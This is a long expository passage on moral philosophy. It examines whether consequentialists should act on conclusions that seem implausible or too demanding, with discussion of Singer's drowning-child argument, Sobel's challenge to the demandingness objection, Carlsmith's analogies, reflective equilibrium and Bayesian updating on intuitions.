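# Should a consequentialist act on conclusions that seem implausible or too demanding?

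## Consequentialism and three kinds of conclusion that seem wrong

Consequentialism is the moral view that we should judge an act by how good its outcome is compared with the outcomes of the alternatives. Consequentialists think breaking a promise is wrong only when it leaves things worse than keeping it would have. It usually does, but they think someone who can save a life only by breaking a promise should break it. Other moral philosophers think that more than outcomes matters. Deontologists hold that morality consists in following rules such as "do not lie" and "do not steal", and virtue ethicists hold that it is a matter of good character.

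Few people deny that outcomes matter, but consequentialist reasoning sometimes leads to conclusions that hardly anyone finds believable. It may imply that a person on a comfortable income must give most of it away, that a doctor should break a serious moral rule just this once, or that a charity should spend its whole budget on a project that is unlikely to succeed. Some philosophers respond by rejecting the theory. Others distrust the calculation, or advise people to follow an ordinary moral rule whatever the result. Still others accept the conclusion and admit that they will only partly live up to it.

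### Utilitarianism and expected value

Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism according to which an outcome is good to the extent that it contains well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. Its classic defenders were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who wrote between the late eighteenth and early twentieth centuries. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that Richard Chappell co-wrote, divides the theory into four claims: only outcomes ultimately matter, only well-being makes an outcome good, a given amount of well-being is worth the same whoever has it, and an outcome's value is the sum of the value of the lives in it. A consequentialist can reject any of the last three. G. E. Moore, for instance, counted beauty and knowledge as good alongside pleasure.

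The simplest version applies this standard directly to single acts. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston 2014) defines an act as right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have produced more overall well-being. Suppose a person can do any of seven things, and we rank the seven worlds that would result by how much well-being they contain. If one world comes first, the act leading to it is obligatory and the other six are wrong, even a close second. If two worlds tie for first, either act is right. The total includes the well-being of every creature capable of it, anywhere and at any future time. Nothing else affects the ranking, so an act's disloyalty or criminality matters only through its effects on well-being.

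Nobody can foresee all those effects, so many consequentialists work with expected value. To find the expected value of an act, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a relief agency can either save 75 people for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000. The expected value is 75 lives for the sure option and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives for the risky one, so an agency that maximizes expected value takes the risk, despite a 90 per cent chance of saving nobody. *Types of Utilitarianism* reaches the same two totals by comparing the 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 with a 50 per cent chance of saving 150.

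Judging an act by its likely results can give the opposite verdict from judging it by its actual results. The same chapter describes a doctor whose patient has a chronic runny nose. The only treatment has a 1 per cent chance of curing her and will otherwise kill her. The doctor gives it, and she recovers. No alternative would have turned out better, but the decision was reckless. Many philosophers think there is nothing here to argue about, since "right" can mean either "best in fact" or "best on the evidence". Someone who still has to choose has only the evidence to go on.

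### Required, permitted and supererogatory acts

Ordinary moral thinking sorts acts into three kinds, rather than ranking options and forbidding all but the best. Some acts are required, some are forbidden, and many are merely permitted, meaning that one may do them or not. In 1958 the philosopher J. O. Urmson argued that this scheme leaves something out. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) takes as the start of the modern debate, was a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save the people around him. Calling the act "merely permitted" doesn't capture how good it is, but it would be odd to say that the soldier's comrades, who stayed where they were, failed in a duty. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good to do but not required.

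Standard act utilitarianism has no place for this category. If the soldier's leap would produce more well-being than anything else he could do, it is obligatory, and if something else would produce more, the leap is wrong. The leap is optional only if it ties with another action for producing the most well-being. *The Demandingness Objection*, another chapter of the same textbook, reports critics' complaint that this makes utilitarianism a morality only for saints.

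### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right or best, whether or not anyone uses it to decide. A decision procedure is the method a person actually uses to choose. For example, an anaesthetist might use a checklist before every operation, with one step being to ask again about allergies. The checklist is her decision procedure. The criterion for good preparation is that the patient comes through safely, which is not an item on the list. For most patients the allergy question changes nothing, and skipping it would save a minute without harming anyone. But she can't tell in advance which patients those are. If she drops the checklist and asks in each case what will be best for this patient, she may well do worse by that same criterion.

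Utilitarians have long said that people need not use their theory to make each decision. Bentham did not expect people to calculate pleasures and pains before every moral judgement, and Sidgwick wrote that the end that supplies the criterion of rightness need not be the end people consciously aim at. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, compares this to golf, where the ball obeys the laws of physics although the golfer calculates no forces while planning the shot. Amanda Askell, in an online essay called *Act utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gun whose sight is out of line. The goal is still to hit the target, but the way to hit it may be to point the gun two feet to the right.

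Philosophers usually cite Bales's *Act-utilitarianism* (1971) for the distinction. Critics had objected that nobody could apply act-utilitarianism in practice, or that trying to apply it led to paradox. Bales replied that such objections bear on a way of making decisions, not on the account of what makes acts right.

A utilitarian should use whichever decision procedure would in fact lead to the most well-being when they use it. Eggleston suggests that for most people this is probably something close to common-sense morality. On his view, a good decision procedure is more than a set of tips for finding the best act, because someone who has one values honesty and friendship for their own sake and feels guilty at the thought of setting them aside. Askell would give direct calculation a larger role in a few decisions, such as choosing a career or allocating a government budget, where the stakes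 are high, there is time to think, and nobody needs to lie or betray anyone's trust to act on the answer.

In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker agrees that consequentialists should decide mostly by rules, but thinks it "can be problematic" to recommend rules for deciding and then give them no part in what makes acts right. For example, when the anaesthetist asked the question on a day when skipping it would have been best, she did what a sensible consequentialist would advise but still acted wrongly, judged by actual results. Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, would let the best set of rules determine which acts are right.

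### Moral intuitions and moral heuristics

When people say that a consequentialist conclusion "seems wrong", they are usually reporting a moral intuition, which is a judgement that something is right or wrong that they have not inferred from an argument. Kauppinen (2012), in *Moral Intuition in Philosophy and Psychology*, warns that psychologists and philosophers use the word differently. Psychologists define intuitions by how they arise. For Jonathan Haidt, a moral intuition is a judgement that appears suddenly, with a feeling of good or bad attached, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Philosophers care more about how intuitions are used in arguments, and treat them as starting points that need no further proof, or at least as data that a moral theory must either fit or explain away.

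We can treat something as data without treating it as certain. A stick half in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. In *Intuitionism in Ethics*, Bedke describes a view on which moral intuitions are similar. On this view, they are states in which something seems true, but they can mislead, and a person can have them without believing what seems true. A utilitarian could then feel an intuition at full strength and still reject it.

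A moral heuristic is a simple rule for deciding what to do, such as "keep your promises" or "do not lie", that usually leads to good decisions but sometimes leads to bad ones. An intuition is a judgement about what is right or wrong, and it can conflict with a heuristic. Someone who has promised to meet a colleague and then comes upon a road accident may judge at once that stopping to help is right, even though it means breaking the promise. A person may also follow a rule from habit without any view about the particular case. But long use of a rule can shape people's intuitions, and then it becomes hard to tell whether an intuition reflects something morally important or only the habit of following the rule.

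### Conclusions that are costly, that break rules, or that rest on long shots

The consequentialist conclusions that people find hard to accept fall roughly into three groups, and the doubts about them differ.

Some conclusions demand a great deal of the agent. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines wanting a new $100 pair of shoes when the old pair is dirty but serviceable. A charity could use the same $100 to save someone's life. Giving the money away seems to produce more well-being, so on the standard theory buying the shoes is wrong. The same reasoning applies to the next purchase, to evenings in front of the television, and to the choice of a career. Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond is the best-known argument that people really must give up far more than they do. Hardly anyone thinks it would be bad to give the $100, but requiring people to give up so much seems wrong.

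Other conclusions require the agent to harm someone or break a moral rule. In a case philosophers call Transplant, five hospital patients will each die without a new organ, and a sixth person, who is there for routine tests, is a match for all of them. A doctor could kill the sixth to save the five, the operations would succeed, and nobody would ever find out. Five lives contain more well-being than one, so the theory seems to imply that the doctor should go ahead, and most people find that abominable. The person harmed is not the agent and has not agreed to the harm. The theory can also seem to require breaking a moral rule for a small gain. W. D. Ross, a critic of utilitarianism writing in 1930, imagined a case in which keeping a promise would bring one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would bring someone else 1,001. Ross thought that so small a gain could not justify breaking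 the promise.

A third group of conclusions rests on vast stakes or tiny probabilities. Suppose a foundation can save 100 people for certain, or can spend the same money on research that has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. The expected value of the research is 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1,000 lives, ten times that of the certain option. By that measure, the foundation should let the 100 people die and fund a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing. The calculation is the same as the relief agency's, with more extreme numbers, and repeated double-or-nothing gambles can make them more extreme still. Large numbers can have a similar effect even when the outcomes are certain. If well-being simply adds up, preventing enough mild headaches is better than saving one person's life.

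These cases challenge different parts of the theory. Someone who thinks the shoes are permissible may still accept expected value, and someone who refuses to gamble on the billion may be willing to give away half their salary. Actual decisions can also belong to more than one group. For example, an accountant who embezzled from clients to fund the foundation's research would be breaking a rule for a benefit that is unlikely to occur.

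### Whether it is true, whether to act on it, and whom to blame

Arguments about such conclusions often confuse three questions: whether the conclusion is true, whether to act on it, and whether to blame someone who does not. *Consequentialism is for making decisions*, a short post on an internet forum, describes a common argument that depends on this confusion. The argument is that consequentialism sets a standard nobody can meet, so if it is correct, everybody is bad and ought to feel guilty. The author replies that the theory directly answers only the question of what to do. Condemning and punishing are separate acts, which a consequentialist has to judge by their own results.

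Suppose a pharmacist has given a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity for years, and a friend argues that a third would be better. Suppose the friend is right that giving a third year after year would do far more good, even after counting the burden on her. But she once tried giving a third, was miserable, and within a year had stopped giving altogether. If the same thing would happen again, the attempt would bring the charity at most a third of a year's salary, while another twenty years at a tenth would bring it two years' salary. So she can accept her friend's claim and still have good reason not to act on it, at least not all at once. Whether her friend should reproach her is a separate question. Reproach might shame her into giving more, but it might also put her off giving, and *The Demandingness Objection* argues that utilitarians will usually do better to praise people for steps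 in the right direction.

The answers can also differ in the opposite way. A neighbour of hers might regard giving a third as supererogatory (good but not required) and give a third anyway.

Blame can mean an attitude of disapproval or the act of expressing it. *Types of Utilitarianism* distinguishes the two by imagining a world in which blaming people for an act only makes them do it more. In that world it would be a mistake to condemn a torturer out loud, even though the torturer would still deserve condemnation. On some views, an act can also be wrong without the person who did it being to blame. Sinnott-Armstrong describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home; the bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Utilitarians who judge acts by their actual results say that Alice acted wrongly but that nobody should blame her, because she meant well and could not have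 known. Mill tied wrongness more closely to blame, holding that failing to do the most good is wrong only when the person is also liable to punishment for it. On that view, people ought to give much more to charity than they do, but it is not wrong of them to give less.

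## How the demandingness objection works

### Singer's principle

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Peter Singer (1972) argues that people in rich countries must give up far more than they do. He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. His argument starts from claims that few would dispute. He assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also offers a weaker version of this principle, on which we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

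Peter Singer illustrates the weaker version of his principle with a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it. The man ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddying his clothes hardly matters and the child's death would be very bad.

Almost everyone agrees that the man should wade into the pond to save the child. But the principle takes no account of distance, so a refugee whose name the giver will never know has the same claim as a neighbour's child. It also takes no account of how many other people could help. If several bystanders have noticed the child and are doing nothing, the man still has to wade in. Singer uses this point against the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 because £5 from everybody in similar circumstances would be enough for the refugees. That would follow if everybody were going to give £5. Since most people will give nothing,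 a larger gift will prevent more suffering, and the principle requires it.

Under the stronger version of Singer's principle, people must keep giving until giving more would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it would prevent. Singer concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty, although most people consider it good but not required.

Even the stronger principle is less demanding than utilitarianism, because it requires us only to prevent bad things. In a world where nobody suffered, it would require nothing, whereas a utilitarian would still have to make happy people happier.

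### Why the demand repeats

The man at the pond ruins one set of clothes and goes home, but a donor who has paid to save one child faces the same choice again, slightly poorer, because the next gift could save another. The reasoning about the $100 shoes also applies to every later purchase. Tanyi (2015), in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, points out that someone who applies this reasoning to every spare pound will end up very poor.

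We can work out roughly where the reasoning stops. Suppose that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being:

well-being = ln(income)

An extra dollar then adds about 1 ÷ income. It adds 1/1,000 of a unit for someone living on $1,000 a year and 1/60,000 for someone living on $60,000, so it is worth 60 times as much to the poorer person. If the richer person gives away half her income, a dollar is still worth 30 times as much to the poorer one, and when she is down to $10,000 it is worth ten times as much. So many people live on about $1,000 a year that her gifts hardly change how poor the next recipient is, and the gap narrows almost entirely because her own income falls. On these figures she must keep giving until she too lives on about $1,000, or until giving more would do harm in some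 other way. She will usually reach the second limit first. A nurse who gives away her bus fare, for example, may lose her job and have nothing to give next year. But most people on $60,000 could give a great deal before reaching that point.

Donors can also pay for things that save lives. GiveWell, which researches how much good charities do per dollar, lists four programmes in *Our Top Charities*. For grants made from 2022 to 2024, the estimated cost of saving a life ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets. Someone earning $60,000 a year who gave a tenth of it to these programmes could therefore expect to save at least one life a year.

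These estimates are rough because, as GiveWell (2017) warns, they depend on limited data, informed guesses and subjective value judgements, for instance about whether a programme will work as well as it did in the study that tested it. But even if the true cost were ten times the highest estimate, the same donor would still save a life about every nine years. One donor is also unlikely to run out of opportunities. In 2025, GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes it considers highly cost-effective, and in September 2026 it expected to direct about $1 billion that year.

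### The objection as an argument

Critics of consequentialism turn this result against the theory. Their argument has two premises:

1. If consequentialism is true, people on comfortable incomes must give away most of what they have.
2. People on comfortable incomes do not have to give away most of what they have.

Therefore, consequentialism is false.

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well, so a consequentialist has to reject one of the premises. Some reject the first, either by arguing that the theory requires less than it appears to or by revising it so that it requires less. Singer, defending his own principle, rejects the second. He sees no reason why his conclusion should count against his position rather than against our ordinary standards of behaviour. Most people are self-interested to some degree, so few are likely to do everything they ought to do, but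 he thinks it would hardly be honest to treat that as evidence that they have no duty to do it.

*Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (White 2017) points out that people can believe the second premise for different reasons. They may judge, from particular cases, that nobody has to give so much. In that case the theory fails to match what morality requires, though they may have no idea why. Or they may believe that there is a general limit on how much morality can require of anyone, which explains why nobody has to give so much. White contrasts this with the complaint that utilitarianism permits too much, for example by letting someone seriously harm one person to bring small benefits to many. Critics who make that complaint think the act is wrong without believing in a general limit on how much a morality may permit, whereas those who press the demandingness objection usually do have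 in mind a general limit on how much it may require.

Sobel's *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* uses the life of Harriet Tubman to show the appeal of such a limit. Tubman escaped slavery in Maryland and went back between 13 and 19 times to lead between 70 and 300 people to freedom, although she suffered from seizures and there was a reward for her capture. She later worked for the Union army as a spy and a nurse, and she died nearly penniless. Yet she could probably have made one more journey, and she might have rescued a few more people by going to places that were easier to reach than the area where she had family. If a moral theory implies that Tubman acted wrongly, it is tempting to conclude that the theory is unsuitable for human beings.

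### What is supposed to be excessive

Those who think consequentialism is too demanding disagree about what makes it so. The simplest answer is that it can require too large a sacrifice in a single act, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. But most moral theories require a large sacrifice in some circumstances. For example, a driver who has killed someone may have to go to prison rather than let an innocent passenger take the blame.

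Some critics therefore look at the cost over a lifetime. Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, describes Garrett Cullity's distinction between two ways of assessing it. If we assess the cost iteratively, we consider each gift on its own, and the next few thousand dollars will nearly always seem a small price to save a life. If we assess it aggregatively, we add the next gift to everything the donor has already given, and at some point the total is too much.

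White sees a difficulty in setting such a limit. If it is fixed, a donor who has reached it need give no more, however desperate other people are and however easily she could help them, which is hard to believe. If it rises with other people's need, critics have to say that, in the world as it is, the money would do too little good to justify the sacrifice. They would have to say, for example, that a stranger's life-saving medicine is not worth going without a new pair of shoes. Critics can answer that they are comparing totals, and that the donor would give up nearly all comforts for her whole life. But then they must also count all the lives she would save.

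Bernard Williams was concerned more with the projects around which people have built their lives than with how much well-being they lose. In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), he describes George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thinks that a utilitarian must tell George to take the job, and that this is the wrong answer.

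A utilitarian might reply that the calculation already includes George's distress, but Williams thinks this misses the point. George sees his opposition to these weapons as part of what his life is about, not as an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against other people's feelings. Williams finds it absurd to expect George to set it aside whenever other people's plans change the calculation, and he calls this "an attack on his integrity". He traces the problem to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do.

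Williams did not think that such commitments always take priority. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to release nineteen of them if Jim, a visiting botanist, will shoot one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but denied that this was obvious.

Tanyi argues that integrity and demandingness are separate complaints, since a theory can disregard people's commitments without requiring large sacrifices. George's case supports this. On the utilitarian view he should take the job, which would pay decently and relieve the strain on his family, so he would be better off materially.

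White suggests that people find the responsibility utilitarianism gives them excessive. In his sense, people are responsible for something if others can properly ask them to justify it. Suppose a swimmer drowns because nobody on the beach was paying attention. The lifeguard has to answer for the death, but the sunbathers don't, because only the lifeguard had a duty to watch. If utilitarianism is true, everyone is always in the lifeguard's position toward everyone they could have helped.

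White thinks that having to justify pursuing one's own satisfaction would be a burden even for someone who never had to give anything up. He imagines a woman who hates her job and wants to write novels, although she would do more good by staying and donating her salary. Even if she were permitted to quit, she would have to regard her own satisfaction as her justification for leaving other people worse off than they might have been. White does not claim to have shown that morality must spare people this burden. A utilitarian could reply that she need not dwell on it, since she does not have to use the theory as her decision procedure. But she would still owe the justification if anyone asked, and White finds that demanding.

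Portmore, in *Consequentialism and Moral Rationalism*, argues that a theory can be too demanding even when it requires very little. He imagines a world in which everyone is rich and happy. He owns three computers, including a light laptop for travelling. Someone even richer, who already has four, would enjoy the laptop slightly more than he does. Singer's principle would not apply, since nobody is suffering, but utilitarianism would require Portmore to give that person the laptop.

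Portmore's explanation is that the agent lacks decisive reason to do what utilitarianism requires. A person has decisive reason to do something if, all things considered, there is not enough reason to do anything else instead. Portmore argues that utilitarianism, which requires whatever produces the most well-being, sometimes requires an act the agent has no decisive reason to perform. An example is letting one's partner die to save a stranger whose life will contain one more second of mild pleasure than the partner's. But morality can require only what we have decisive reason to do, he argues, so utilitarianism is false. Portmore thinks most philosophers, including many utilitarians, would agree about the partner. Utilitarians who are untroubled by the case reject the premise about decisive reasons and hold that morality can require more than we have most reason to do.

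### Joe's kidney and Sally's life

The best-known challenge to the objection is Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007). Sobel asked how people decide that one theory is more demanding than another, rather than trying to show that consequentialism requires little or that our intuitions about its demands are unreliable.

Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. The outcome would be better overall if Joe gave her a kidney, so consequentialism requires him to. Most people think that this is too much to require of Joe, and that he is allowed to refuse. Suppose that losing a kidney would reduce Joe's well-being by 10 units and that dying would reduce Sally's by 100.

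| | Joe's loss | Sally's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism: Joe must give, and does | 10 | 0 |
| Common-sense morality: Joe may refuse, and does | 0 | 100 |

If a theory is too demanding when it leaves someone with too large a burden, then common-sense morality is more demanding than consequentialism. Sally, who needs a kidney to survive, could complain that common-sense morality requires her to give up her life so that Joe can keep a spare kidney, yet nobody raises the demandingness objection on her behalf.

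Sobel infers that the objectors must think a loss that a theory requires someone to bear matters more than a loss it permits someone to suffer by not requiring others to help. If they compared only the size of the losses, they could not side with Joe, whose loss is much smaller. But this weighting is very close to the distinction between causing harm and allowing it, which consequentialists reject. So the objection can persuade only people who have already rejected consequentialism on other grounds. Sobel concludes that we should reject the theory "independently of the Objection or not at all".

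Looking at whole lifetimes does not strengthen the objection. If everyone did what consequentialism requires, the average person's life would be at least as good as under any rival theory, because consequentialism requires whatever does the most good. Critics can find it more demanding only by counting what people lose when they comply and leaving out what they gain when others comply. The complaint that consequentialism never gives anyone a weekend off does not help either because, as Sobel replies, people whom nobody helps are also badly off at weekends.

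Sobel also points out that some required costs do not seem too demanding. Someone who freely makes a great many promises cannot complain that keeping them is a burden. He takes this as further evidence that we first form a view about what people owe each other, and then call a theory too demanding when it requires more than that.

### Prohibitions that can cost a life

Shelly Kagan and Liam Murphy had already argued that the size of the sacrifice alone cannot be the problem, by comparing duties to help with duties not to harm. Suppose Joe refuses, and Sally could save herself by kidnapping him and taking his kidney by force. Common-sense morality forbids this, so Sally must accept her own death, a far greater sacrifice than consequentialism requires of Joe. Yet hardly anyone thinks the prohibition is too demanding. Murphy concludes that when we object to a demanding duty to help but not to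 an equally demanding duty not to harm, our objection must be "parasitic on some different and unrelated ground". *The Demandingness Objection* makes a similar comparison with wartime, when many philosophers readily accept that people may have to give up their property or their lives.

Kagan also argued that if people may give their own interests extra weight because morality would otherwise be too demanding, then Joe may keep his kidney, but people may also harm others for their own benefit, unless there is an independent reason why they must not. Anyone who wants to let Joe keep his kidney but forbid such harm therefore needs a principle about harming, and that principle cannot be based on the size of the sacrifice.

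Kagan and Murphy considered only the losses of the person who has to act. Sobel thinks his own argument goes deeper, because he also counts the losses of the person who gets no help.

### How good is Sobel's argument?

One reply, which fits Murphy's view of what a theory demands, is that common-sense morality does not demand Sally's death. Murphy agrees with Sobel that the objection fails. But when someone makes an optional gift, we do not attribute the benefit to the moral theory that permitted it, so he thinks we should not attribute permitted losses to the theory either. Sobel answers with a morality just like our own, except that everyone may do whatever they like to Joe. It does not require Joe to bear any loss, but he could surely complain about it. This shows that permissions can be a burden, although the example permits people to harm Joe, while Sally complains only that nobody has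 to help her. A critic could treat the two complaints differently, but that would again depend on the distinction between harming and not helping, which Sobel argues the critic has to defend first.

Other critics say that the sacrifices a moral theory requires are special because people have to impose them on themselves. Brian McElwee argues that hardly anyone can find the motivation to make such sacrifices on a large scale. White replies that what people are willing to do depends partly on what they believe they must do, and partly on upbringing and social institutions that may themselves deserve criticism. Disobeying an evil order from someone in authority is also very hard, but we do not conclude that nobody has to. Sobel adds that if self-imposed sacrifices were the problem, we could make a theory less demanding by requiring people to take each other's kidneys by force instead of giving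 up their own, but this would not improve the theory.

Fiona Woollard offers a better reason for attending to the person who has to act. She thinks it should generally be reasonable to expect people to choose to do what morality requires, an idea close to Portmore's. Sobel replies, first, that this helps only if people have much stronger reason to look after themselves than to help strangers. If we have strong reasons to promote everyone's good, our reasons may be as demanding as consequentialism. Second, if losing a kidney gives Joe enough reason to refuse, losing her life should give Sally enough reason to take the kidney by force. To forbid that, a defender of Woollard's view has to say that the reasons against causing a loss are stronger than the reasons against allowing one. This is a serious problem for a defender who wants the demandingness objection to stand alone, but someone who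 believes on other grounds that reasons against harming are especially strong can accept it.

Sobel's argument also depends on there being someone like Sally, who stands to lose more than Joe does. In some cases nobody stands to lose more than the person asked to make the sacrifice, as when a woman might have to die to spare millions of people a headache each. A critic can say that this is too demanding on her while counting required and permitted costs equally. Sobel replies that such a critic must treat one unit of benefit to each of ten people as different from ten units to one person, which is another departure from consequentialism that needs its own defence. He adds that this version of the objection would not support the usual complaints, because it favours Sally in the kidney case. It also favours the recipients of most donations to effective charities, where a few thousand dollars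 may save a life.

Critics can accept most of this and still reject consequentialism. Sobel does not argue that the distinction between required and permitted costs is false, and many people find it plausible. They think that stealing a stranger's kidney is much worse than refusing to give her one. If they are right, consequentialism does ask too much, because it ignores this difference. But they cannot cite the size of the demand as an additional reason to reject the theory. They have to defend the distinction itself to a consequentialist who does not accept it.

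Sobel's argument also leaves the more modest form of the two-premise argument unrefuted. He shows that the size of the cost does not explain why Joe may refuse, but he does not show that Joe must give. If Joe really may refuse, consequentialism is false, whatever the explanation. Sobel allows for this, and says that he is targeting only the claim that demandingness is a fundamental fault. The feeling that the theory is too demanding could still be a sign of some other fault.

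Sauchelli similarly thinks that critics may do better to argue directly against the principles that make consequentialism demanding, but that the objection is still a useful reminder that a moral theory for human beings must not require what they cannot do. He also separates two features of the theory that people may be reacting to: impartiality, which forbids a parent to favour her own child over a stranger, and the requirement to do the most good possible. A theory could have either feature without the other. For instance, a theory that let people favour themselves but required them to maximize their own well-being might still seem too demanding, since most people think they are allowed to turn down something that would be good for them.

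## Whether seeming too demanding is evidence that a claim is false

It may seem obvious to Joe that he is allowed to keep his second kidney, even if he cannot explain why. Many people react the same way to Singer's conclusion about famine relief. They feel sure that the argument is wrong before they have found a flaw in it, because they think morality could not require so much of them. They are treating the size of the demand as evidence that the conclusion is false.

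### Wrong turns and expensive treatments

Carlsmith (2021), in *Care and demandingness*, observes that people do not treat demandingness as evidence against a claim in other subjects. Suppose a family has been driving for three hours when someone suspects that they took a wrong turn at the start, which would mean driving all the way back. They would have good reason to be annoyed, but the long drive back is not evidence that they took the right turn.

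Judgements about value work the same way. When a thing's value does not depend on how expensive or difficult it is to get, the expense or difficulty is no evidence that it has little value. Carlsmith imagines someone who will lose both legs without a very expensive treatment. It would be absurd to conclude from the price that losing one's legs is not so bad, because the price does not affect how bad it is. Similarly, the food at a good restaurant is no worse for people who live 100 miles away.

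Rejecting a moral premise because acting on it would demand too much is reasoning backwards. How much future people matter does not depend on how much we would have to sacrifice to protect them, though Carlsmith mentions people who argue that we should give future generations less weight because we would otherwise have to sacrifice a great deal for them now. Denying an unwelcome truth does not avoid its consequences either, just as a family that takes a wrong turn and drives on regardless only gets further from where it wants to be.

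Carlsmith allows that when a claim demands a lot of us, we have good reason to think harder about whether it is true. Similarly, someone facing a long drive to a restaurant may want to read a second review first for more evidence about the food, even though the length of the drive is not itself evidence about the food.

### Obligations as rules that a community enforces

Carlsmith makes an exception for the view that moral obligations are rules people agree to live by and to enforce through blame and other penalties. On this view, obligations are rather like taxes. If a government sets taxes too high, many people will not pay, and voters may not accept the government in the first place. Similarly, a rule that nearly everyone will break is hard to enforce, so an extreme demand is evidence that no such obligation exists. The limit might still be high. Carlsmith notes that people who did not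 know whether they would be rich or poor might all agree to a demanding rule.

The forum post *Morality Is Still Demanding* criticizes people for escaping the demandingness objection by calling large gifts supererogatory without giving any reason except convenience. One commenter replied that an act is obligatory only if we all agree to think badly of anyone who fails to do it. Nobody could keep to such an agreement about giving away everything above subsistence, the commenter argued, because people who give away even half their income strike us as extremely good. The author answered that the post was not about blame but about people who act on a piece of moral reasoning when it supports a small donation, yet feel no pull from it when it supports a large one.

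Both of them can be right, because a consequentialist could tie obligation to blame, as Mill did, and still hold that the reasons for giving the second half of one's income are as good as the reasons for giving the first. Carlsmith's exception therefore exempts people from blame for keeping the money, but they may still be doing wrong in the consequentialist's sense.

### Whether "is" and "ought" claims differ

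Some commenters on Carlsmith's essay thought the comparison with treatments and wrong turns fails. One pointed out that the argument about the legs has a missing premise, that people should pay to prevent very bad things from happening to them. The price of the treatment cannot count against the claim that losing one's legs is very bad, but it might count against the missing premise, which is a claim about what people ought to do.

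Most critics of consequentialism accept that a child's death is terrible but deny that they must give up nearly everything to prevent it. Few of them infer from the cost of mosquito nets that the death matters little, so Carlsmith's examples don't describe them well. Singer's principle is itself a claim about how much people must give up, so critics who say it demands too much are not confusing the size of the sacrifice with the value of the life saved. Carlsmith's comparison works well against the argument for discounting future generations, but less well against these critics.

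Comparing morality with other things we care about puts some pressure on the objection that a moral claim is too demanding. People who love their children or want to keep their legs don't expect protecting them to take little sacrifice, and they make the sacrifice because they think it is worth it. Carlsmith suggests that we have less reason to expect a limit on what morality can demand the more we think of it as an extension of what we care about, rather than mainly as a restriction on pursuing it.

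Another commenter argued that many groups have tried to recruit people to moral causes that take over their whole lives, and that most of those groups were wrong. If so, a large demand is some evidence that a claim is false, much as a letter asking for bank details is some evidence of fraud. The strength of this evidence depends on who makes the claim and what they stand to gain. It is weak against Singer, who was not asking for money for himself and whose argument readers can check step by step.

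### Reflective equilibrium

Critics can object that the conclusion seems false, as well as objecting to the burden of acting on it. *Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* distinguishes two ways such intuitions can be evidence. An intuition may justify a belief directly, as long as nothing counts against it, or it may be a credible starting point for reflective equilibrium.

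Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that John Rawls proposed it because he worried that our judgements contain "irregularities and distortions". People who use the method start with judgements they made in good conditions for thinking about morality. They look for principles that would account for those judgements, and when a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise one or the other.

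Suppose a reader of Singer's article believes all of the following:

1. The man at the pond must save the child.
2. Distance makes no moral difference.
3. The number of other people who could help makes no moral difference.
4. She does not have to give away most of her income.

The first three beliefs do not strictly contradict the fourth, but together with the facts about charities they make it hard to defend. She can look for a principle that explains why the pond is different, decide that distance matters after all, or give up the fourth belief. The method does not determine in advance which belief she should drop. Fanselow, in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, proposes that she keep whichever belief contributes most to the coherence of all her beliefs. According to *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, one very firmly held belief may outweigh many weaker ones, but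 a large number of weaker ones may also outweigh it.

So the fourth belief counts as evidence against a theory it conflicts with, but it isn't enough on its own to refute the theory. Someone who uses this method properly could not dismiss either the belief or the theory merely because the two conflict.

### How much an intuition should change our minds

We can make this more precise with Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and the odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is:

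posterior odds = prior odds × P(seems false | true) ÷ P(seems false | false)

The prior odds are the odds before we take the intuition into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(seems false | true) is the probability that the claim would seem false to us if it were true.

Suppose a teacher reads Singer and, judging by the argument alone, has a credence of 60 per cent that she ought to give away most of her income. Her prior odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. But the conclusion seems wrong to her. If she thinks that such a conclusion would probably seem wrong to her whether or not it is true, she might put that probability at 0.8 if it is true and 0.9 if it is false. Her odds then fall to 1.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 1.33, so the intuition lowers her credence only slightly, to 57 per cent.

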